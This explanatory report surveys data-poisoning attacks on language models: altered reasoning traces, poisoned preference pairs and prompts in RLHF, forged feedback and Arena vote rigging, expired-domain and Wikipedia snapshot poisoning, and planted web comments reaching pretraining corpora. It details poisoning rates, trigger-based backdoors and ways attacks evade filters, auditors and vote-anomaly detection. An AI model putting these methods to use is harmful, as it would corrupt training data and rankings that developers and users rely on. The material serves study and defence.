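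Developers have recently begun to train models on reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that set out each step before the final answer. Some public collections get tens of thousands of downloads a month. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, so people are unlikely to read many of them closely. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning for ten organic chemistry problems in s1K, a public set of 1,000 traces. They left the questions and the correct final answers unchanged, then trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on the altered set.

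This model recommended a nonexistent textbook in 79% of its answers to requests for chemistry study materials, but never on other topics. In another version, altered chemistry traces led the model to recommend a particular VPN service in 69% of its answers about online privacy. False beliefs were harder to plant. The model repeated a false claim about chemistry in 43% of relevant answers and exaggerated the anonymity that VPNs provide in 22%. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that such claims compete with correct information from pretraining. The strongest effect came from programming data, where altering 200 of 20,000 traces led the model to use an unverified software package in 98% of the relevant programs.

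The researchers describe this as transfer between unrelated tasks, which makes it sound stranger than it is, because only the questions were unrelated. The altered traces discussed the textbook or the VPN, so the model was trained on the planted material. A search for odd product names might have found that material, but a check of the final answers would not have.

Someone who used the poisoned dataset would also have seen the model improve. Compared with the model before any training on traces, its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 78% to 88.2%, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 39.4% to 51%. The 990 clean traces probably produced most of these gains.

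Automatic screening worked poorly. A filter for text that a language model rates as improbable flagged 15% of the poisoned traces and 18% of the clean ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each trace for consistency. At a setting that wrongly flagged 14% of clean traces, it caught only 18% of the poisoned traces in which the planted material blended in smoothly. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an even harder case, a poisoned dataset that survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They recommend examining the trained model as well as the data.

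### How a preference pair reaches the final model

Labellers who compare responses usually influence a chatbot through a reward model, a separate model that scores each response to a prompt by predicting how much people would like it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) sets out the usual steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Labellers rank responses, and the developer combines their judgments, for example by majority rule, and trains a reward model on the results. The developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

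Let *s*(*x*, *y*) be the score for response *y* to prompt *x*. In the standard approach, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers *y*⁺ to *y*⁻ is

σ( *s*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *s*(*x*, *y*⁻) ),

where σ is the logistic function again. Training minimises the average of −log of this chance over all the pairs. Suppose the reward model gives one response a score of 1.0 and another 0.5, so it predicts that 62% of labellers would prefer the first. If the labeller does prefer the first, the loss is 0.47 and training widens the gap a little. If a malicious labeller picks the second, the loss is 0.97 and training pushes the scores the other way. That push is stronger, because the label was less expected. It also affects other responses, since the reward model learns which features go with being preferred. If enough pairs favour praise of a certain company, such praise will raise the score of responses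 that no labeller has seen.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) followed poisoned pairs through this whole process. The researchers trained the chatbot with a simple method called Best-of-N. The model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the model on the highest-scoring one. They did this three times.

Repeated selection can turn a slight bias into a strong one. If 5% of a model's responses contain some planted opinion, and the reward model always scores those highest, the chance that at least one of 32 responses contains it is

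1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%.

So about 81% of the examples in the next round of training would contain the opinion.

The researchers tried to make the model speak well or badly of six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They used two public datasets. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) contains preferences inferred from Reddit votes, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains comparisons between chatbot responses. They added 3,500 pairs to SHP (1% of the original number) and 2,000 to HH-RLHF (4.6%). They also planted responses among the supervised examples.

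Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the opinion the attacker wanted became more common over the three rounds and appeared in at least 10% of responses at the end. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts to plant praise, the final model praised the target in at least 95% of its responses. In five of the attempts to plant criticism, criticism appeared in 3% of the final model's responses or fewer. The most successful attacks would also be the easiest to notice, because users would soon complain about a chatbot that praises Coca-Cola whatever the question.

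Testing the reward model on ordinary pairs from HH-RLHF would not have revealed the poison, though, because its accuracy was 71.8% both with and without it. When the researchers used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned chatbot's responses, it picked few that contained the planted opinion until most of the chatbot's responses contained it. They therefore suggest using different sources of data for the reward model and the supervised examples, so that one corrupted source cannot affect both.

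An ordinary labeller can only rank existing responses, and so has less power than the attacker in *Best-of-Venom*, who wrote the responses as well as the labels. Even with this limit, Wang, Wu and colleagues showed in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that switching selected rankings could make a model write longer answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites earlier mathematical work which found that an attacker who adds preference pairs may need a large number of them to mislead this kind of training. The results from *Best-of-Venom* suggest that far fewer can be enough to teach a narrow habit, such as praising one company.

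### Whether larger models resist better

Larger models are not necessarily more resistant to poisoned preferences. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, training them mainly with DPO, which needs no reward model.

In one attack, researchers edited 3% of the preference pairs in the HH-RLHF dataset so that the preferred response mentioned a chosen company, politician or political issue whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Averaged over four such targets, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen1.5-14B. Model size did not explain the difference. In the Llama 2 family, the rise was 12 points for the larger model and 67 for the smaller one. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54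 for the largest.

In the other attack, Fu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 5% of the UltraFeedback pairs, so that the quality of the model's responses dropped when the trigger appeared. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the drop in average quality grew with each increase in model size, from 16 points in the smallest to 33 in the largest. Helpfulness fell far more than honesty.

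Results from experiments with supervised examples are just as mixed. Wan and colleagues found that larger models were easier to fool when judging texts, but lost fewer points when attacks were designed to make them fail at every task. In *Thought-Transfer*, attacks became more successful as models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. None of these results support relying on size as a defence, although all the models tested were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

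The ranking of models in *POISONBENCH* also depends on the trigger. For Llama-3-8B, changing the trigger phrase raised the success of one attack from about 6 points to 97.

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model, but some of their own figures show little effect at low poisoning rates. According to the curve they fitted for Llama-3-8B, the model mentions the company Tesla in 0.06% of responses with no poison, about 0.25% at a poisoning rate of 1%, and about 4.5% at 3%.

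### Prompts without answers or votes

Reinforcement learning needs prompts but no written answers, because the model writes the responses and a reward model scores them. Companies can take those prompts from users. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether users could poison a model with prompts alone.

Their attack uses prompts that lead a chatbot to write something toxic that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Training then makes such responses more likely. The researchers looked for such prompts that also contained a political figure's name, which served as the trigger. These prompts made up 1% of a set of 4,000, or 40 prompts. The researchers estimate that two to ten people could reach this rate, depending on the size of the dataset, based on how many prompts the average user contributed to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

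Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the prompts and measured the toxicity of its responses on a scale from 0 to 1. With prompts selected from existing text, toxicity was 0.109 without the trigger and 0.138 with it, an increase of 26.5%. With computer-optimised prompts, toxicity rose from 0.078 to 0.254, an increase of 226.9%. The second percentage is so large partly because toxicity without the trigger was so low.

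The results are too erratic to show how dangerous this channel is. Raising the poisoning rate did not reliably increase the harm, and at 5% the optimised prompts produced a toxicity of only 0.179. In one test on a very small model, random prompts that happened to contain the trigger did about as well as the optimised ones. The reward models were also simple classifiers that detect toxic or negative language, which are probably easier to fool than a reward model trained on many human comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that a better reward model would weaken the attack, and that a chatbot like ChatGPT might refuse many of the prompts.

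### Which attacks a real contributor could carry out

The poisoning rates look similar across these studies, but the attackers have very different powers.

| Study | What the attacker supplies | Data and poisoning rate | Main effect | Who has such access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Task examples, with wrong or correct labels | Ten tasks; about 2% of examples | 92.8% of test texts misjudged with wrong labels, 55.6% with correct ones | Volunteers who submit to open collections |
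| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole preference pairs and supervised examples | SHP, 1% of pairs; HH-RLHF, 4.6% of pairs | 18 of 24 attacks succeed | Dataset publishers |
| Chen and colleagues | Prompts only | 1% of 4,000 prompts | Toxicity up 26.5% or 226.9% with the trigger | Any user whose prompts the developer reuses |
| Fu and colleagues | Edited responses or swapped labels | HH-RLHF, 3% of pairs; UltraFeedback, 5% of pairs | Mentions up by 1 to 82 points, depending on the model | Dataset publishers; labellers could only swap labels |
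| Chaudhari and colleagues | Altered reasoning, with questions and answers unchanged | s1K, 1% of examples | Product recommended in 79% or 69% of answers | Dataset publishers |

Of these attacks, only the prompt attack is open to everyone, as is the attack through prompts and votes in *LLM Hypnosis*. The prompt attack has the least convincing results, and it assumes that the developer picks the attacker's prompts for training.

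A volunteer could do what Wan and colleagues did, but would have to get examples accepted into several datasets. A contractor may be in a better position to poison the data, because on a team of 20 labellers who share the work equally, each handles 5% of the pairs, as much as any preference attack in the table used. The contractor could swap labels but could not normally insert praise for a company, because the model writes the responses.

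Publishers have all the access these attacks require. They could copy a respected dataset, change 1% of it and upload the result under a new name. They would then have to persuade developers to use it, and none of the studies tested whether they could. SHP is unusual because its responses and votes both come from Reddit users. In principle, people could have influenced it by posting and voting before its creators collected the data.

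### Why preference labels are hard to audit

A reviewer can look up the boiling point of water to check a sample answer, but can't look up whether a labeller was right to prefer the shorter of two condolence letters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy. Labels also vary with the instructions and with the labeller's culture, expertise and fatigue.

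Disagreement between labellers is common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that labellers disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) also found disagreement when it compared language models as labellers of BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the samples. The researchers estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the dataset.

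Disagreement over labels can persist even when more people or experts are asked. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier research in which people continued to disagree about the meaning of sentences as more ratings came in. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), specialists who rated the safety of mental-health responses disagreed because they worked from different professional frameworks and values.

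This makes a dishonest labeller hard to detect. Suppose 100 labels in a set of 10,000 are malicious, and an auditor asks a second person to label everything again. If the second person disagrees with 80% of the malicious labels and 20% of the honest ones, the auditor will have to investigate 2,060 disagreements, only 80 of which involve malicious labels. A reward model is not a much better check. In *Best-of-Venom*, even clean reward models disagreed with more than a quarter of ordinary labels.

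An attacker can make swapped labels even harder to detect by choosing pairs in which the two responses are about equally good. Fu and colleagues did this to make their swaps less conspicuous. Any one swap then looks like an honest opinion. An auditor has a better chance of spotting a pattern, such as one labeller who keeps favouring the same company, but needs to know who chose what. Major public datasets often have only one labeller per pair or keep only the combined verdict, so this information may be missing from the data people download.

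For some tasks, developers can base the reward on an automatic check instead of preference labels, for example by testing whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this leaves no outside preferences for an attacker to corrupt. But tasks such as writing condolence letters have no such check, and checking only the final answer would not have caught the poisoned traces in *Thought-Transfer*, where every answer was correct.

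## Weak identity checks in feedback and voting systems

A rating is useful evidence only if the developer can tell who gave it and which response it was about. Two hundred thumbs-ups suggest that a response is good if they come from two hundred people, but if one person gave them all, they show only that this person wants the response to look good. A developer who can't tell these cases apart can't limit each user's influence or find the other ratings from someone caught cheating.

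Identity checks in feedback systems fail in three ways. The software may accept records it should refuse, such as a rating filed under somebody else's name. One person may pose as many by opening extra accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Or an outsider may cause an honest user's browser to submit feedback without the user's knowledge. Each problem needs its own fix. Reliably recording who is logged in prevents forged names, but it doesn't stop someone who has opened fifty real accounts. It doesn't stop submissions made through an honest user's browser either, because that user's login is genuine.

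### Feedback under another user's name

Organisations install Open WebUI on their own servers so that staff can chat with language models and rate the responses. Versions before 0.9.5 let any logged-in user file feedback under another user's name, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45396* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws.

A feedback form should supply the rating, and the server should fill in who sent it. Open WebUI accepted extra information with the form and let it overwrite the sender's identity. Programmers call this kind of flaw mass assignment. The Open WebUI flaw has a medium severity score of 5.4 out of 10, and upgrading to version 0.9.5 fixes it.

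According to Open WebUI's own advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-RJMP-VJF2-QF4G* (2026), the software ranks models directly from the feedback records, so false records could move a model up or down. The feedback list that administrators see, and the copy they can export, would show the false author.

Even without the flaw, a dishonest employee could have skewed the ranking a little by rating unfairly under their own name. The flaw let them pose as many colleagues who agreed, and an administrator who investigated would have blamed the wrong people. The scoring rules add to the effect because, according to Open WebUI's *Evaluation*, when a user likes one of several responses to the same question, every other model in the comparison records a loss.

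It is less clear whether forged feedback could have reached a model's training. Open WebUI saves a snapshot of each rated chat. According to its documentation, these snapshots will later help users fine-tune (further train) their own models, but this feature is still in development. An administrator could export the feedback and train on it anyway, but the advisories describe no case of this. The confirmed risk is that an organisation would choose the wrong model. Feedback stays on the organisation's own server by default, so forged records would normally affect nobody else.

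### Tricked users and unlocked databases

EmbedAI is an application for asking a language model questions about documents. The security company Black Duck (2024) found that an attacker could make EmbedAI users unknowingly upload false data by getting them to open a malicious web page (CVE-2024-5185). This attack, called cross-site request forgery, works because a browser may attach a user's credentials to a request even when another site's page triggered it. Applications normally prevent such attacks by checking that each request came from one of their own pages.

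Black Duck tried three times to contact EmbedAI's developers and got no answer. In May 2024 it published its findings and advised removing the application from networks immediately. Black Duck says the false data enters the application's language model but doesn't describe any training. EmbedAI is a tool for questioning documents, so the data more likely goes into a store that the model searches when it answers. If so, deleting the false document would undo the damage.

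Some servers don't check users' identities at all. ITPro's *Enterprises beware, your LLM servers could be exposing sensitive data* reports on a search by the company Legit Security for vector databases open to the internet. A vector database stores passages of text as lists of numbers so that an application can find the passages closest in meaning to a question. Legit Security found about 30 servers holding company or private data. On some of them, strangers could change or delete the contents without exploiting any flaw. Those contents included a medical chatbot's patient records, a company's questions and answers, and an estate agency's property data.

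Legit Security also calls this data poisoning, but these applications look up the data rather than train on it. False entries could still cause serious harm, for instance if the medical chatbot gave dangerous advice. But the owner can repair the chatbot by restoring the database, and can easily prevent the problem by requiring a login, setting permissions, and keeping the server on a private network.

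### How many votes it takes to move a model on Chatbot Arena

The best-studied voting system is Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers launched in May 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Companies advertise their models' high ranks, which gives them a reason to cheat.

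Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same logistic function as a reward model. On the site's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two scores. A model that is 10 points ahead should win only 51.4% of the time, so a small number of votes can reverse the order of two close models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. The researchers picked those votes with hindsight, and an outsider can't delete votes, but the result shows how narrow the lead can be.

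Hiding the models' names is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that this protection is weak. Models word their responses differently, and a simple classifier that counted words could tell with about 95% accuracy whether a response came from a chosen model. A model's owner can identify its responses even more easily, by logging everything the model writes and looking for a match.

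The researchers then simulated an attacker on a copy of the site's records, which contained about 1.7 million votes. Within the top five, moving a model up one place took between 322 and 1,236 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, and the attacker had to submit 206,000 prompts to cast them because the target model rarely came up.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) describes a way for attackers to waste fewer prompts. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also help the target. If a rival just above the target loses to a third model, its score falls and the target may overtake it. In simulations with 20,000 dishonest votes, this method raised models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 when the attacker voted only in matchups that included the target. The models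 started at about 92nd place on average, so these gains would have been worth less commercially than a move near the top.

| Study | Votes in the data | Dishonest votes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 55,000 | 10% of the votes on one model | Up at least 4 places |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | 322 to 1,236 | Up one place within the top five |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 | Up about 10 places on average |
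| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Under 2,000 | Up 2 or 3 places for many models |

The attack in *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, appears to need a much larger share of the votes than the one in Huang and colleagues' study. This is mostly because Fleisig and colleagues count votes on any pair of models, while Huang and colleagues count only votes on the target. Moving a model one place in the earlier study took 18,000 to 60,000 prompts, or about 1% to 3.5% of the votes on record, which is similar to the newer result.

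Fleisig and colleagues also found that the effort grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard now has over 5 million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000 votes. Nobody could cast that many by hand, and an attacker who automated the voting would need to look like many different people. The smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the study's dataset and are easier targets.

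New models are also easier targets because they have fewer votes. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, though it usually collects more (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). At that minimum, 100 dishonest votes would be 10% of the total, the share that Zhao, Rush and Goyal tested in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024).

Zhao and colleagues also ran a small test on the live site in October 2024, using a program to submit 100 prompts and getting past the site's bot detection. They voted only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking. Two models that launched two days later wrote 20% of the responses the researchers received, because the site shows new models more often. A company that knows when its own model will appear could reach it with far fewer prompts than in the simulations.

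These studies show what an attacker could do, but not that anyone has done it. When Huang and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard.

### What the site does about it

Huang and colleagues reported the problem to Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and worked with its operators on defences. They express the cost of an attack as

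⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × *c*_account + *N* × *c*_action + *c*_detector.

*N* is the number of actions the attacker needs, and *m* is the number each account can take before the site blocks it. The three costs are the price of an account, the price of an action, and the one-time cost of building the classifier, about $440. The brackets mean rounding up. With no defences, one account is enough and actions are nearly free, so the attack costs about $440.

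Limiting accounts to 100 prompts each would force the attacker who needed 206,000 prompts to obtain 2,060 accounts. Requiring a phone number or an established social media profile would make each account more expensive, and most honest users already have one. The site could also ignore prompts that someone has used before. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would add about $2.20 per prompt to the attacker's costs, because each prompt would need a new classifier. That comes to roughly $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. Ignoring repeated prompts would do much less to stop a company that can recognise its own model's text without a classifier.

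The site already had bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and a rule against counting votes when a model had revealed its name. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records stronger measures:

- In July 2025 it strengthened its existing filter for repeated prompts, which keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common ones. The filter removes about 10% of all votes.
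- In the same month it improved its filter for prompts that try to find out which model is answering. These accounted for under 4% of votes.
- In September 2025 it began removing votes from users whose voting patterns were statistically abnormal.

Detecting abnormal voters works best against careless attackers. Huang and colleagues tested a method that estimates how likely an ordinary user is to cast a given series of votes. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking on those votes. They proposed publishing slightly inaccurate scores so that anyone copying them would stand out, but this makes the ranking less useful to everyone else. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who cast about a fifth of their votes normally could cut the detection rate to 20% and keep most of the gain.

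Identity checks can't stop manipulation that uses honest votes. In another simulation, Fleisig and colleagues added votes only on prompts in a language that the target model handled well. With Hungarian prompts, one model rose from 33rd place to 18th. Every vote reflected a real preference, and the distortion came entirely from the choice of prompts. The researchers suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

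Outsiders cannot easily tell how well Arena's defences work now, because Arena has not published how many votes the September 2025 filter removes. Arena also still invites people, in its *FAQ*, to submit as many votes as they like.

### When votes become training data

A rigged leaderboard misleads people who are choosing a model. The same votes can also affect how developers train models, because Arena shares them. The research group that ran the site, LMSYS (2024), promised in its policy to release 20% of the votes periodically, with the prompts and responses, partly to help improve models. From July 2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* extended this to all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but only some of the prompts and responses. Under the current policy, Arena also gives companies conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models.

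A record with a prompt, two responses and a vote has the data preference tuning needs. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have trained reward models on data from open voting sites. Potato's *Model Arena* documentation covers a tool that lets research teams run their own comparisons, and describes a button that exports the votes as pairs ready for DPO or KTO.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained on a mix with 70% Arena data scored 112% higher than its baseline on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. Developers also tune models to appeal to the voters. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta did this with a version of Llama 4 that reached second place. The model Meta released to the public lacked that version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

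Someone who rigs a ranking votes for one model whatever it writes, so a developer who trained on those votes would mostly teach a new model to imitate the favoured one. To plant a particular claim or habit, an attacker would need to vote on prompts about that subject. In *LLM Hypnosis*, 100 such examples were enough to affect a small model. But an Arena voter gets responses from two randomly chosen models, which makes it harder for an attacker to get the text they want. The public datasets are also much larger than the training sets in that experiment. One released in July 2025, which *InterPol* (2026) used to simulate vote manipulation, has about 140,000 votes.

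There is no confirmed public case of forged feedback, extra accounts or tricked users changing a trained model. To confirm one, a developer would have to identify the false records, retrain the model without them, and compare the two versions. Companies rarely publish such comparisons, and the false records would be difficult to find if the system had recorded the wrong author or none.

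## How planted web text reaches a pretraining corpus

Anyone can publish text on the web, but most of it never reaches a model's pretraining data. Take a comment that a stranger leaves under an article on a travel blog. Before a model can learn from it, the comment has to get through four steps:

1. A crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies, has to fetch the article. Many developers use the copies in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new crawl roughly every month. Some sites block crawlers.
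2. Extraction software picks the readable text out of the page's code. It discards menus and other clutter, and sometimes the comments too.
3. Filters discard pages that are too short or repetitive, in the wrong language, or poor in quality according to an automatic classifier.
4. Deduplication removes pages that nearly match others.

The comment's inclusion probability is its chance of getting through all four. Most early research on poisoning ignored this probability and assumed that the attacker's data was already in the training set.

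### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) first demonstrated in practice that an outsider could get chosen content into the huge datasets that developers collect from the web. One of its two attacks exploits how publishers share image datasets. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the publisher of a dataset such as LAION-400M usually releases a list of web addresses, each with a caption, instead of the images themselves. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses.

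When an image dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses and captions, the images can change after the list is published. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and put new images at the listed addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new images with the old captions. This is called split-view poisoning because the publisher and the downloader see different content at the same address.

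In 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have expired. In PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs from 2010, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.3% in a large LAION dataset from 2022. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its creators spent collecting it.

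Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains to see whether people still downloaded the datasets. The researchers served only error messages and recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test the effect on a model, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. Although these images made up only 0.00025% of the data, the model misidentified the targeted picture in 60% of trials.

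They also searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content, which could be a sign that someone had already carried out such an attack. The only match was a domain whose new owner used it to show advertisements.

As a remedy, Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers add a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The downloader recalculates the code and discards any image whose code doesn't match. Six of the datasets now provide hashes, and the researchers added the check as an option to the most popular download program.

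Checking images against their original hashes stops the attack completely, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded more than half of the images still available. A more tolerant hash would keep most of them, but attackers can design images that fool it.

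### Edits timed to a snapshot

The other attack, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, targets text. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule. If an edit appears just before the software copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the site ten minutes later.

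The researchers estimated, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. They used public records to work out how precisely someone could predict when the software would copy each article, and how long volunteers took to undo bad edits. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions are often easier targets because copying them takes less time and is more predictable.

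These figures assume that the attacker faces no other obstacles. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive users, so the researchers don't expect anyone to reach 6.5%, but an attacker targeting only a few articles would not need to.

Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, which would make it harder to predict when a given article will be copied. Carlini and colleagues calculate that spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles from an edit that lasts 2.5 hours, the average time it takes to detect vandalism. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Volunteers undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism in the snapshot to about a fifth. Neither remedy helps much with articles that few people watch, or with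 edits that look reasonable to a human reader.

The researchers had no comparable remedy for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to review changes. One possible defense is to trust a claim only if it appears on many unrelated sites, so that planting it on a few would not be enough.

### A comment's chances of reaching the corpus

Wikipedia is a small target. It accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open pretraining corpus. Most of the rest comes from ordinary websites, and an outsider can't know which of their pages will end up in the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how much planted text would get through anyway if someone posted comments on a great many sites. Their formula multiplies three probabilities:

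P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered).

P(injectable) is the share of crawled pages where an outsider can place text. The researchers checked 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. P(captured) is the chance that a comment on such a page survives crawling and text extraction, which was 71.9%. P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then gets through the filters. Simple rules about features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of pages, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. Together that makes 5.5%. The result is

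0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% of pages. Deduplication made no difference, probably because it compared whole pages, and two articles with the same comment are still different pages.

Graf and colleagues simulated the injection to avoid harming real sites. They replaced the comments in stored copies of web pages with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the software used for Dolma 3. They also confirmed on private test sites that a newly posted comment appears in the text a crawler saves.

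The filters mostly rejected pages for reasons unrelated to the planted comments. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones. The researchers also had a language model revise comments over several rounds to get past the filters, but this did not significantly raise the survival rate.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would reach 0.13% only by trying to plant text on every page in the crawl. A more realistic goal might be 250 planted documents, which were enough to create a backdoor in an earlier experiment. That would mean trying about 190,000 pages, most of which would have no comment section.

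The 3.4% is probably too high for someone without accounts on the sites, because it includes every page with comments. In a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments let people comment without an account. If the other two probabilities stayed the same, counting only those pages would reduce the result to about 0.03%. Sites may also have spam protection that doesn't show in a stored copy. The filtering estimate comes from a single set of filters, and commercial developers may use very different ones.

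### Lowering one factor at a time

The formula multiplies three factors, so halving any one halves the result, and reducing one to zero stops the attack. Different people control the three factors, so each can reduce theirs without waiting for the others. The changes in this table are hypothetical.

| Change | P(injectable) | P(captured) | P(not filtered) | P(include) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034 | 0.719 | 0.055 | 0.13% |
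| Website owners block half of the planted comments | 0.017 | 0.719 | 0.055 | 0.07% |
| Extraction software removes nine tenths of surviving comments | 0.034 | 0.072 | 0.055 | 0.013% |
| Filters pass half as many pages with planted comments | 0.034 | 0.719 | 0.028 | 0.07% |

Website owners can require people to log in, limit how often they post, and moderate comments. WordPress, a program for building websites, runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so safer default settings there could have a wide effect. Developers can have their extraction software treat comments differently from the article or remove them. This looks like the most direct remedy, but some comments are worth keeping, such as a correction to a recipe or an expert's answer to a question. Stricter filters discard more useful text because they keep or reject whole pages, so a good article can be lost because of a bad comment.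 Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier.

The researchers also checked whether advertisements might offer another way in, since advertisements, like comments, let outsiders put content on other people's pages. They found no text advertisements in the more than one million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do.

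Graf and colleagues then opened 10,000 pages with software that does run the code. Most advertisements appeared in separate frames, whose contents browsers keep out of the page's own text. A few slots contained text, but it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, and none of it came from an advertiser. The study did not cover sponsored articles or other advertisements that a site's owner inserts directly.

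Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. This offers much more protection against crude backdoors than against propaganda. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite poisoned pages, planted strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of them, and a trigger phrase for a backdoor survived in 6.7%. But planted claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

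### What planted claims did to small models

To test whether such claims affect a model, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They mixed in short question-and-answer texts that favoured one company over a rival. The pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. The planted texts made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. The researchers then applied instruction tuning, a form of post-training on supervised examples, using only clean data.

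The researchers tested the models on questions that were not in the training data. For each question, they compared the model's probability for an answer favouring the attacker's company with its probability for the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would favour the attacker's company about 50% of the time, and the clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added.

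| Parameters | After pretraining, 0.001% poison | After pretraining, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
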